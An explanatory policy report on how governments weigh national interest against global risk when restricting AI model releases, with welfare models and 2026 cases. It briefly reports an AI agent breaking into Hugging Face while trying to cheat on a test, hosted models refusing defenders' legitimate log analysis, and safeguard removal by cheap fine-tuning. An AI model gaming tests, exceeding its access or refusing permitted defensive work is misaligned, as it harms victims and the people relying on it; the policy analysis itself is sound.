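# National interest and global risk in decisions to release or withhold AI models

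## What does a government decide when it restricts the release of an AI model?

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, called weights, produced by an expensive training process. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. The company that trained it ordinarily decides who else may use it and on what terms. Releasing a model means making it available to others, which can range from giving a few customers supervised access to putting the file on the internet for anyone to copy. Governments mostly left decisions about release to the companies until 2026, when the United States ordered one company to cut off foreign users of its strongest models and China proposed export licences for Chinese models.

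A government that restricts the release of an AI model decides who gets a capability and who does not, and the two groups often live in different countries. Restraint here means withholding, delaying or narrowing a release. The company can still train models and use them in-house.

National interest is the security, prosperity and standing of one country, as its government judges them. The definition includes the government's judgment because scholars of international relations have never agreed on what the national interest contains. Some assume it consists of power and security, while others see it as only the sum of what influential domestic groups want. Global risk reduction is a fall in expected serious harm to people everywhere, with each possible harm weighted by its probability.

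National interest and global risk overlap, since every country is part of the world. But national interest also includes export earnings and diplomatic leverage, which are benefits rather than averted harms, and global risk includes harm to foreigners, whom a government may or may not care about. A policy can therefore benefit a country while making the world less safe.

### From locked file to public download

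The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) arranges the forms of release on a scale. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Next comes hosted access, through an app or through an interface that lets customers' own software send requests. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it a little further for their own purposes. In all these cases, the model stays on computers that the company controls. The company sees each request and can refuse it, fix a fault for everyone at once, or close an account.

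A company decides who gets access to a model separately from how it provides that access. It may serve only trusted partners, which are organisations that it or a government has vetted. It may choose a staged release, offering the model to increasingly large groups so that faults show up while few people can exploit them. It can also release one model in two forms. According to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic did this in 2026 by giving the public Fable 5, with safeguards, and a limited group Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted.

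Releasing open weights is different in kind because the developer publishes the file itself, and anyone who downloads it has a complete working copy that runs without the developer's knowledge. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take the file down, which stops casual users, but determined users will find a copy elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone install a correction. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that such models come with "no undo button", and they doubt that licence terms can make up for this. Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models even though the licence forbade military use.

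Anyone who holds a model's weights can also remove its safeguards, because the model learned to refuse dangerous requests through training and further training can undo this. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing harmful material from the training data resists such tampering ten times more effectively than defences that developers add afterwards, though the model may also lose some useful abilities.

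A government can therefore withhold a model today and allow its release next year, but it cannot undo a release. This is an argument for caution, though a limited one, because delay also harms people whom the model would have helped to protect. A closed model's weights could also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

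Keeping weights closed also sacrifices considerable benefits. Open models let researchers with small budgets study and adapt advanced systems, for instance to languages that large companies neglect, and let hospitals run a model without sending patients' records to a third party. Much of this benefit goes to people outside the country where the model was made.

### How a government steps in

The mildest step a government can take is to ask developers to submit their models for review. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lets developers volunteer their most capable models for up to 30 days of government examination before any other trusted partner gets them, and choose those partners together with officials (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The order expressly creates no power to license releases.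 *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) points out that a major developer can decline. Outsiders cannot easily judge how the system works, because the White House finished the framework in August but did not publish it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, CBS News, 2026). A bill from November 2026 would make the examination compulsory and would generally tie deployment to the recommendations of the National Security Agency (*Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, MeriTalk, 2026).

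Export control is much blunter. Ten days after the order, the US Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic requiring a licence before any foreign person used Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. The letter was legally new because it treated use of a model as an export. The law firm Mayer Brown noted in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department had for years told industry that someone abroad who merely uses software on an American server has received no export.

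China's Ministry of Commerce proposed different criteria in a draft it issued on 16 October 2026. A developer would need a licence to export the weights of a large model that meets any one of three thresholds. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists them as 10²⁶ computing operations in training, two trillion parameters (roughly, the numbers in the model's file), or a place in the global top ten on public evaluations. By 20 October, no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold, but four had passed the parameter threshold.

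The Chinese draft would leave hosted access free of controls, according to a state-media account that The Business Times quoted in *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). It would instead restrict the model file, whereas the American letter restricted foreigners' use of a model that never left the company's servers. The draft also covers some technology for finding software flaws with AI, according to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The draft was still a proposal in early December, though exporters already had to register.

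Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This could work for a hosted model, but it would mostly fail for one with open weights because copies would already be online. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* makes the same point about China. A government that wants to control open weights therefore has to act before publication, when it knows least about what people will do with the model.

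### Marginal risk

Before publication, then, officials have to estimate how much harm a release would do. Counting every harmful act that someone might commit with the model overstates it, because some of those people would have managed without. Researchers therefore look at marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already allow:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

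Estimates of the risk with the model and the risk without it should both include everything else a criminal could use. The OECD's *AI openness* gives search engines and closed commercial models as examples of this baseline. If a competitor's product explains an attack as well as the model does, the two risks are nearly equal. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that the ability that had alarmed officials was widely available from other models, and that people who defend computer systems used it every day. Anthropic had a strong incentive to set the baseline high, because it had just lost its customers for two products, but this form of argument is standard.

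The best-known weakness of marginal risk assessment is that the baseline moves, because each release becomes part of what "already exists" when the next one is judged. If ten successive releases each add 3 per cent to the risk that existed before them, each looks tolerable, but together they raise the risk by about a third. The OECD calls this the "boiling frog" effect and advises governments never to rely on marginal assessments alone. It also observes that marginal risk can differ from country to country. A ministry that measures it only at home may therefore reach a different figure from one that measures it for the world, even with the same model and the same evidence.

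Marginal risk can also be negative. Attackers can use a model that finds software flaws to break into systems, but defenders can use it to find and fix the same flaws first. Bengio and colleagues write that Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent built for this work, reportedly helped stop an attempt to exploit a flaw in 2025. If attackers already have an equally good tool, releasing the model adds little to what they can do and a lot to what defenders can do, so expected harm falls. Withholding it then makes the world less safe, by an amount that depends on how fast each side would have caught up on its own. This doesn't necessarily hold in every field. In biology, one study that Bengio and colleagues cite suggests that attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

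### Four kinds of restraint

Since withholding can raise or lower global risk, and can separately help or hurt the country that does it, there are four possible cases.

| | Withholding lowers global risk | Withholding raises global risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Withholding helps the nation** | Withholding a model that helps people make pathogens | Keeping a flaw-finding model from foreign defenders when rivals already have its equal |
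| **Withholding hurts the nation** | Forgoing a profitable but dangerous open release | A ban that loses sales and leaves defenders exposed |

The decision to restrict a model that could help someone create a pathogen is easy. An epidemic crosses borders, so a government that keeps such a model from spreading protects its own population along with everyone else's. Several companies acted on a similar worry in 2025, adding safeguards to new models when, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A ban on all use of a model that finds security flaws, at home and abroad, is just as easy to reject. Its maker would lose customers and hospitals everywhere would keep holes they could have closed, so the ban would be a mistake whatever one thinks about duties to foreigners.

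A government that blocks a dangerous open release to protect people around the world gives up a national benefit. According to ChinaTalk, openness has brought Chinese companies trust and users worldwide, even though it has cost them revenue. National and global interests therefore conflict here too, but a government would need national interest as an excuse only for allowing the release, not for restricting it.

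The remaining case is the flaw-finding model. Suppose a country's companies have built one and rival intelligence services already have something as good. Keeping it from foreign banks and power companies doesn't deprive the rivals of anything, but it may still benefit the country. The country can repair its own systems first, its spies can keep using flaws that nobody abroad has found, and it can bargain with allies over access. Meanwhile, foreign defenders have to face well-equipped attackers without a comparable tool. This is the only case in which a government has to appeal to its national interest to defend restraint that leaves the world in more danger.

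The example depends heavily on its assumption about rivals. If they have nothing comparable and would get the model through a wider release, withholding it might lower global risk, and the case would belong with the pathogens. Governments seldom know for certain which situation they are in. The law firm Slaughter and May reported a real instance of such a policy in *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Limits on Mythos 5 remained for organisations outside the United States after Washington lifted its June restrictions. Knowing who had access is not enough to determine whether those limits raised global risk.

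People who argue about such a case often fail to separate what the government did, whether it was rational, and whether it was right. The record can establish what the government did, at least in part. Whether the decision was rational depends on how much the government counts harm to a foreigner against equal harm to one of its own people, a ratio that a simple formula can make exact. A government that counts foreigners for nothing may reason flawlessly when it keeps the flaw-finding model at home, but that does not show it is morally entitled to count them for nothing. Good evidence about rivals' capabilities will not answer that moral question. A government with a defensible concern for foreigners can still withhold a model in error because it has misjudged what its rivals have.

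Official statements are a poor guide to how much weight a government gives foreigners relative to its own citizens. In Executive Order 14409, the president gave his purposes as American security, American intellectual property and American leadership in AI. A government that cared nothing for foreigners would have written that, but so might one that cared about them a good deal and was addressing its own agencies about their jobs.

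## When does withholding a model make the world less safe?

Whether withholding a flaw-finding model raises global risk depends largely on how long attackers and defenders would each have to wait for something as good. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, includes these waiting times in a mathematical analysis of a developer deciding what to do with a finished model that is useful but dangerous. He made up the input numbers for illustration, so they can't settle any real case, but the equations show which facts would.

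### Who has to wait

Commey divides the model's potential users into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as intelligence agencies and organised criminal groups, have the money and skill to get around a restriction. Opportunistic adversaries misuse whatever is cheap and easy to get, so there are more of them once a model is public. Defenders are the many separate organisations and volunteers who protect computer systems.

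The developer has four policies to choose from:

- **Controlled access:** the developer hosts the model or admits only approved users, indefinitely.
- **Defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model now, and the public gets the weights later.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** the developer publishes the weights at once, with the model's refusals in place. Experts can strip these out, but they may stop casual misuse.
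- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the developer publishes at once with few safeguards or none.

When access to a model is controlled, outsiders look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, train a model of their own on the hosted model's answers, buy access through a middleman, or wait for a foreign company to release something comparable. Commey assumes that a group that hasn't yet succeeded has the same chance of succeeding each week. Each group then has a single yearly rate of success, λ, and waits 1/λ years on average. The rates of independent routes add up. If theft alone gave adversaries a rate of 0.5 a year and foreign releases added 0.45, their average wait would fall from two years to just over one.

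Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. To compare the groups, he counts the time that each spends with the capability and gives later years less weight, using a discount rate ρ of 0.35 a year. At that rate, a moment one year from now counts about 70 per cent as much as the present. A group that finds its substitute at time T and keeps it forever has e^(−ρT)/ρ discounted years of access. The average value of e^(−ρT) is λ/(λ + ρ), so expected access under restriction is

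A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

Immediate release would give both groups a score of 1/ρ, or 2.86 discounted years. Under restriction, sophisticated adversaries score 0.95/(0.35 × 1.30) = 2.09 and defenders score 0.70/(0.35 × 1.05) = 1.90, so adversaries lead by about 0.18. Since A always rises with λ, adversaries lead under restriction exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. However, A measures only discounted time with access and does not account for what each group does with the model.

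An official may care more about a particular date. By time t, a group has found a substitute with probability 1 − e^(−λt), and in that case release gives it nothing new. If the model is worth q units of capability to the group, release adds

q · e^(−λt)

on average. In the baseline, the model is slightly more useful to sophisticated adversaries (q = 1.10) than to defenders (q = 0.95). One year on, release has added 0.43 units to the adversaries and 0.47 to the defenders. At any date within about the first seven months, though, the adversaries have gained more, because most of them would not yet have found a substitute. Opportunistic adversaries have hardly any other route, so release gives them nearly the full benefit at any date.

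### Better overall or safer?

Commey ranks the policies as a social planner would. The planner adds up the benefits of access, subtracts expected harm, and subtracts a one-time loss because nobody can recall open weights. In a simplified version, where harm rises in proportion to capability, there is often a threshold for the adversaries' rate. Take the net loss that release would cause if sophisticated adversaries could never find a substitute, and divide it by all the harm they could do with the model if they had it from the start. If this fraction is θ, release is better than controlled access once the adversaries' rate exceeds

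λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

With θ at one half, release is better if adversaries would wait less than about 2.9 years on average. With θ at 0.9, release is better only if they would wait less than four months. If θ is 1 or more, controlled access is better no matter how short the wait, even against an adversary who already has an equal model. If θ is zero or less, release is better however long adversaries would wait.

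For the full comparison, Commey lets harm rise faster as the adversaries' lead over defenders widens. The best policy at his baseline is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, although he warns against reading that length as advice, since it lies close to the two-year maximum he allowed. He reports only the overall scores. His formulas also give the parts, in the same arbitrary units:

| | Harm from sophisticated adversaries, net of defence | Opportunistic misuse | Irreversible loss | Total harm | Benefits, less cost of delay | Welfare |
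|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defender-first window** | 1.04 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 1.65 | 0.58 | −1.07 |
| **Safeguarded open weights** | 1.03 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 2.08 | 0.97 | −1.11 |
| **Controlled access** | 1.62 | 0.07 | 0 | 1.69 | 0.23 | −1.46 |
| **Minimally restricted open weights** | 0.81 | 1.77 | 0.52 | 3.10 | 1.14 | −1.96 |

Safeguarded open weights are clearly better than controlled access on welfare, but they cause more harm. Publishing the weights helps defenders catch up with sophisticated adversaries, which cuts the harm from that contest by more than a third. But it also gives opportunistic adversaries access and brings the irreversible loss, and these two harms together are larger than the reduction. Open release is still better on welfare because of its other benefits, such as privacy, competition and local control. Those benefits are worth wanting, but they are mostly not what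 people mean when they say that withholding a model makes the world less safe.

The answer depends heavily on whether the options are compared on welfare or on harm. If only the adversaries' rate changes, safeguarded release becomes better than controlled access on welfare once their average wait for an equal model drops below about three years, but it becomes less harmful only once the wait drops below about seven weeks. If the adversaries have an equal model from the first day, controlled access leaves 2.18 units of harm against 2.08 for safeguarded release, so withholding does then make the world less safe. A rise of about 16 per cent in opportunistic misuse would cancel that result. The seven-week threshold comes from invented inputs and is not a real-world estimate, but a government that sees a welfare argument for release should check how much of it concerns safety.

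### How far the results depend on the inputs

Commey had no data for most of his inputs, so he tried 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen of them, spread evenly over ranges he chose. Safeguarded open weights gave the highest welfare in 43.6 per cent of the combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 per cent.

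These figures show the share of combinations in which each policy came out best, within ranges that Commey chose. Nobody knows how likely each combination is in the real world, so the 43.6 per cent figure is not the probability that a developer should publish. The shares also change with the ranges. When Commey narrowed them, controlled access came out best in only 7.7 per cent of combinations. When he widened them, it came out best in 32.3 per cent, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4 per cent.

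The share of combinations in which controlled access comes out best depends most on opportunistic misuse and the assumed benefits of openness. It rises from 2.5 per cent in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse to 38.2 per cent in the highest, and falls from 31.5 to 6.5 per cent as the assumed benefits of openness grow. The speed of adversary substitution matters less, roughly halving the share from 25.3 per cent in the slowest quarter to 12.9 per cent in the fastest. An argument about withholding that considers only whether "they will get it anyway" therefore leaves out the two inputs that affect the result most.

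### When release does more harm

Heavy opportunistic misuse is the clearest reason to withhold a model, and it has already happened. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Their users did not need to steal a model or build their own. Restricting release might have stopped many of them, even if it had not slowed any intelligence agency.

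Irreversible loss is harder to quantify. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. When outsiders found in 2025 that an update to the hosted GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that developers of open models should act on warning signs at a lower level of capability because they can't rely on monitoring after release. Some of the framework's contributors work at Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes leading open models, so this view is not confined to its closed-model competitors.

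Release can also help adversaries more than defenders when defenders find substitutes faster. Commey considers a case in which a model is equally useful to both groups, but sophisticated adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5. After one year, release has added 0.819 units of capability to the adversaries and 0.223 to the defenders, who mostly had a substitute already. A model that is much better for attack than for defence can have the same effect even if adversaries find substitutes faster. If the model is five times as useful to adversaries as to defenders, and the rates are 2 for adversaries and 0.5 for defenders, release adds 0.677 units to the adversaries and 0.607 to the defenders.

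### How far behind are open models?

The best public evidence about substitutes for withheld models concerns open models that can attack computer systems. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested two Chinese open-weight models against earlier closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind closed models, compared with a gap of six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

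Later results are mixed. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model. CAISI (2026) reported that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. Given 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never gained full control, whereas the leading models did so about half the time. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry of the research group Epoch AI, gives a similar lag for GLM-5.3. But the testing company Vals found a small gap in November, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. A DeepSeek open model met 73 per cent of its objectives on simulated networks, and a restricted OpenAI model met 81 per cent. The DeepSeek model fell further behind in the harder of the two scenarios.

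The AISI lag should not be put straight into Commey's equations as an average wait of four to seven months, which would give a rate of between 1.7 and 3 a year, well above his 0.95. The lag is measured between release dates, and a particular group may wait for much less or more time. A spy agency may steal a model in its first week, while a hospital may never manage to run a model that anyone can download. Kimi K3's developer, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that on a general index of ability, the best open model that fits on one server scores ten points below the best open model overall.

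When a foreign company publishes a comparable model, adversaries and defenders can both download it on the same day. A government can therefore use the lag to estimate how long its restriction can hold back people who rely on public downloads, but not to predict whether adversaries or defenders will obtain a comparable model first. Commey assumes that the groups find substitutes independently, which excludes a release that reaches both at once. The simulated networks in the tests had no defenders on duty, and AISI does not claim that open models will match the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

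Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including the time each group needs and the number of attackers whom only a public release would enable. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

### Giving defenders a head start

A defender-first window tries to avoid the choice between withholding and release by putting defenders at the front of the queue. It only works if they finish installing their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is

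μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is again the adversaries' rate. Commey's example has slow defenders (μ = 0.5), fast adversaries (λ = 4) and a window of one year. The chance of success is 0.110. Keeping the window open forever would raise it only to one in nine, because the adversaries usually get there first however long the public waits. With his baseline rates, which assume much quicker defenders, a window of 1.72 years succeeds about 72 per cent of the time.

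In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large American organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 of these organisations with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms excluded. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms, and took no longer to fix them. The increase was only about 40 per cent when they were compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms, according to a summary that Mediafax reproduced.

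The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, but the number they exploited did not change. The share fell because firms disclosed about three times as many flaws, so the drop is not evidence of fewer attacks. Mosk plausibly reads the pattern as a sign that defenders were finding flaws before attackers did. No one can observe whether attackers would have found those flaws later, and these data do not show whether users installed the fixes.

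The window had both good and bad effects on outsiders. Foreigners who use Microsoft's or Apple's software stood to gain from American engineers' repairs. Independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, also shifted their effort. Those who had worked only on the participants' code began to report about two and a half times as many flaws in other companies' products. But Chinese and Russian firms had to check their own software with weaker tools, which also disadvantages anyone who depends on that software. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

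### Where restricted users go

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting models without offering a supervised alternative moves activity to places where nobody can watch it, such as unofficial tools, foreign providers and smuggled hardware. He contrasts this with a regime in which governments restrict models but also pay for access to monitored cloud services, which keeps more users where auditors can see them. He prefers a third regime, with open weights and safeguards built into the chips that run them.

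Gomes's evidence shows that people evade restrictions. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled AI chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent knew or suspected that their employees were using forbidden AI tools. But neither example involves a withheld model or shows that total harm went up. Some smugglers evade any export control, but the control may still stop many others. Gomes has better support for his claim that closing the weights doesn't fully protect a model's safeguards. Researchers removed the safeguards from a hosted OpenAI model for less than 20 cents by training it further through the company's own service. However, the company can close that service, while a publisher of open weights can't stop others from training the model further.

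The best-known example of a defender having to switch models is from July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models. Its staff wanted to use AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the commercial models they tried first refused because the log contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model there also meant that stolen credentials weren't sent to an outside company. OpenAI later disclosed that its own models had carried out the break-in while trying to cheat on a test.

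The case shows that safeguards can block a defender in the middle of an attack, and that an open model can fill the gap. It doesn't show how often this happens, or how the team would have fared with a hosted model that accepted the log. Nor does it show that developers should publish their strongest models, because GLM-5.2 was good enough despite being months behind the best closed ones. Hugging Face says it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. A vetted model that emergency teams keep on their own machines would have served the same purpose, and Commey points out that nobody would have to publish it. Few victims have engineers like Hugging Face's, and Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI objects more generally in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware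 gang can.

The OECD's warning that small marginal risks add up is a reason to be careful with the displacement argument for releasing models. Every open release gives adversaries another way to get a substitute, which raises the rate λ at which they can obtain one when the next developer or government makes its decision. In the earlier example, adversaries relying on theft alone waited two years, and foreign releases cut the wait to one. Someone who then calls withholding futile is right about the present case, but only because others released models earlier. Commey takes the rates as given and assesses one release at a time, so his planner does not count the harm a release does by making the next restriction less effective. Gomes's argument also leaves this out. It is strongest for a model whose equals are already public, and it weakens as the model's lead over others grows.

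### A planner without a country

All of these calculations weigh harm equally wherever it occurs. Commey mentions "domestic defenders" when he discusses a hostile state that already has a substitute, but he gives them no extra weight. His planner would weigh Hugging Face's loss of access to a Chinese model the same as an equal loss to a company in Shanghai. National policies matter in these calculations only through their effects. American support for open models, for instance, helps defenders at home and speeds up substitution abroad.

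In Commey's analysis, a private developer maximises its profit minus the share of the harm it expects to bear itself, so it may restrict a model to protect its revenue or release one because others will bear the harm from misuse. The analysis includes no government that similarly discounts harm abroad. A government can therefore use Commey's planner to judge whether withholding is better for the world as a whole, but not whether it is better for a country that gives less weight to harm to foreigners.

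## How can the weight on national interest be written down?

Adding one number to Commey's analysis would turn his planner into a national government: how much a loss to a foreigner counts against an equal loss at home. Welfare economics, the branch of economics that adds up gains and losses to different people, has a standard way of writing this:

W = N + wF

The government's objective can be written as W = N + wF, where N is the change in welfare for people in the deciding country, F is the change for everyone else, and w is the weight on foreigners. The government picks the option with the largest W. If w is 1, it is impartial between countries, and if w is 0, it ignores foreigners. If w is 0.1, it would accept a loss of up to ten units abroad to gain one at home.

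Anthoff and Tol (2007), in *On International Equity Weights and National Decision Making on Climate Change*, used a formula of this kind to ask how a single country should price carbon. They call a weight of 0 "sovereignty" and a weight between 0 and 1 "altruism", for which they tried an assumed value of 0.1. They call a government with a weight of 1 a "good neighbour", but this is narrower than impartiality, because a good neighbour cares only about the damage it does to others, while an altruist cares how others fare whatever the cause. They also consider a government that must compensate foreigners for all the damage it does. Such a government in effect gives foreigners' money losses a weight of 1, because it must pay the full amount of every loss it causes abroad.

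Officials are more likely to talk of balancing the national interest against the interest of the world. Suppose a government puts a share α of its concern on the nation and the rest on the world as a whole, which is N + F. Then

αN + (1 − α)(N + F) = N + (1 − α)F

This is the same formula with w = 1 − α. A government that puts 90 per cent of its concern on the nation and 10 per cent on the world has a w of 0.1. An even split between the nation and the world gives a w of only 0.5, because the country is part of the world and so is counted twice. An even split between the country's own people and foreigners would give a w of 1. A percentage is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether the nation is being weighed against the whole world or only against foreigners.

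It is also a mistake to subtract a multiple β of the rise in global risk from national welfare N, because N already includes the harm that falls at home. The government would count each unit of domestic harm 1 + β times but each unit of domestic benefit only once. The mixture in the equation above also counts the nation twice, but it includes all of the nation's gains and losses both times, so their relative weights don't change. The government should instead subtract only the part of the risk that falls on foreigners.

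### The break-even weight

Take the flaw-finding model again, in a case where withholding it leaves the world in more danger. Withholding brings the country a gain G, such as a head start on repairs. It also adds expected harm H worldwide, and a share s of that harm falls on the country itself. Foreigners lose a further amount B, the benefits they would have had from the model apart from safety. Compared with release, withholding changes welfare by

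N = G − sH

F = −(1 − s)H − B

Putting these into the formula gives W = G − sH − w((1 − s)H + B). The government does better by withholding as long as this is above zero, which means as long as w is below

w* = (G − sH) / ((1 − s)H + B)

This is the break-even weight, at which the government is indifferent between withholding and releasing. The numerator is the nation's net gain, and the denominator is the loss to foreigners.

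Suppose G is 30, H is 100, s is 0.2 and B is 20. The nation gains 30 but suffers 20 of the added harm, so it comes out 10 ahead. Foreigners suffer the other 80 and lose 20 in benefits, for a total loss of 100. The break-even weight is therefore 10/100, or 0.1. A government that counts a foreigner at a twentieth of a citizen would withhold the model, while one that counts a foreigner at a fifth would release it. If officials subtracted all the added global harm instead of only the foreign part, they would get 10/120, or about 0.08. A government whose weight falls between the two figures would then release the model when, by its own standards, it should withhold it.

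The home share matters a great deal, because it raises the nation's own losses and lowers everyone else's:

| Home share of the harm (s) | Nation's net gain | Foreigners' loss | Break-even weight (w*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 120 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 110 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −10 | 80 | −0.13 |

At a home share of 0.3, the harm that comes back to the country exactly cancels its gain, so even a government that ignores foreigners completely has no reason to withhold. At 0.4, withholding leaves the country worse off, and only a government willing to harm its own country in order to harm foreigners could prefer it. So it's worth checking whether the policy helps the country at all before arguing about how much foreigners should count.

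The result is also sensitive to G. The nation's net gain is a small difference between two larger numbers, so a modest error in either changes it a lot. If an official puts G at 33 instead of 30, w* rises from 0.10 to 0.13, and at 40 it is 0.20. A government therefore doesn't need to exaggerate much to justify a restriction.

The break-even weight can also be above 1, which happens when G is larger than H and B together. If G is 130 and everything else stays the same, the nation gains 110 and foreigners lose 100, so an impartial planner would also withhold, even though expected harm rises by 100. As in Commey's results, the option with higher welfare is not always the safer one.

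When withholding is good for foreigners, the rule reverses, and the government withholds only if w is high enough. Consider a dangerous open release that would earn the country money. Withholding costs the country 15 in lost sales, so G is −15. It also prevents 100 units of harm, a tenth of it at home, so H is −100. On balance, withholding leaves the nation 5 worse off. If B is still 20, foreigners are 70 better off, so the government withholds only if w is above 5/70, or about 0.07. A government with little concern for foreigners is therefore not especially secretive. It withholds the flaw-finding model but releases the dangerous one, because each choice benefits the country.

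### Allies, rivals and everyone else

No government regards all foreigners alike, so a more realistic formula gives each group its own weight:

W = N + w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + …

Suppose that, of the 100 units foreigners lose in the original example, 30 fall on allies, 40 on a rival and 30 on other countries. A government that weights allies at 0.3, the rival at 0 and others at 0.05 counts the foreign loss as 9 + 0 + 1.5 = 10.5. This just exceeds its own gain of 10 from withholding the model, so it releases the model. If 10 units had fallen on allies and 50 on the other countries, it would have counted the loss as only 5.5 and withheld the model. The government's weights and the total loss are the same in both cases. Inferring a single w from its decisions would therefore give inconsistent answers, because w is an average of the separate weights that depends on who bears the loss.

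Economists infer weights from behaviour. In *Fiscal Limits to Protectionism*, Pujolas and Rossbach (2026) assumed that American tariffs were the best policy for some set of goals and worked backwards to those goals. They found that the weight on China's welfare turned sharply negative during 2025. By their estimates, the tariff changes up to January 2026 cost Americans $110 billion a year and foreigners $394 billion. Because both amounts are losses, no single weight of zero or more on foreigners' welfare could make the changes worthwhile. To explain them, the government must have either valued tariff revenue for its own sake, which Pujolas and Rossbach allow for, or counted some foreigners' losses as gains. However, a negative weight estimated this way can also reflect motives the model leaves out, such as using tariffs as a threat in negotiations.

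The best-known argument for negative weights comes from realists, a school of international relations that emphasises power and conflict between states. Since no world government protects states from each other, they reason, a state has to worry when others gain more than it does. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, turned this concern for relative gains into a formula, which Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, reproduces and criticises. With R for the rival's payoff, and otherwise in the notation used here, it is

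U = N − k(R − N)

The state's utility U is its own payoff minus k times the amount by which the rival does better. The number k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap. Multiplying out gives U = (1 + k)N − kR. To compare this with the other weights, divide by 1 + k so that a unit at home counts as 1 again. The weight on the rival is then

−k / (1 + k)

When k is 0.25, the weight is −0.2, so the government values a five-unit loss by the rival as much as a one-unit gain at home. As k grows, the weight approaches −1. At that limit, the government cares only about the gap between the two sides, so any gain for one counts as an equal loss for the other.

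In the example, the rival's loss of 40 now adds 8 to the nation's gain of 10. The remaining 60 units of loss fall on allies and other countries, so the break-even weight on them is 18/60, or 0.3. If the rival counted for nothing, the break-even weight would be 10/60, or about 0.17. A government with this mild concern for relative gains would withhold the model unless it gave people in those countries nearly a third of the weight it gives its own citizens.

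Lieshout shows that the formula does not fit Grieco's own theory very well. Grieco argued that a state will refuse a deal if its partner stands to gain more. Suppose the state would gain 25 and the partner 60. With k at 0.7, the state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is positive, so by the formula it should accept. Lieshout also complains that Grieco neglects what happens if there is no deal. A state facing destruction, for example, will join an alliance even if its partner gains more from it.

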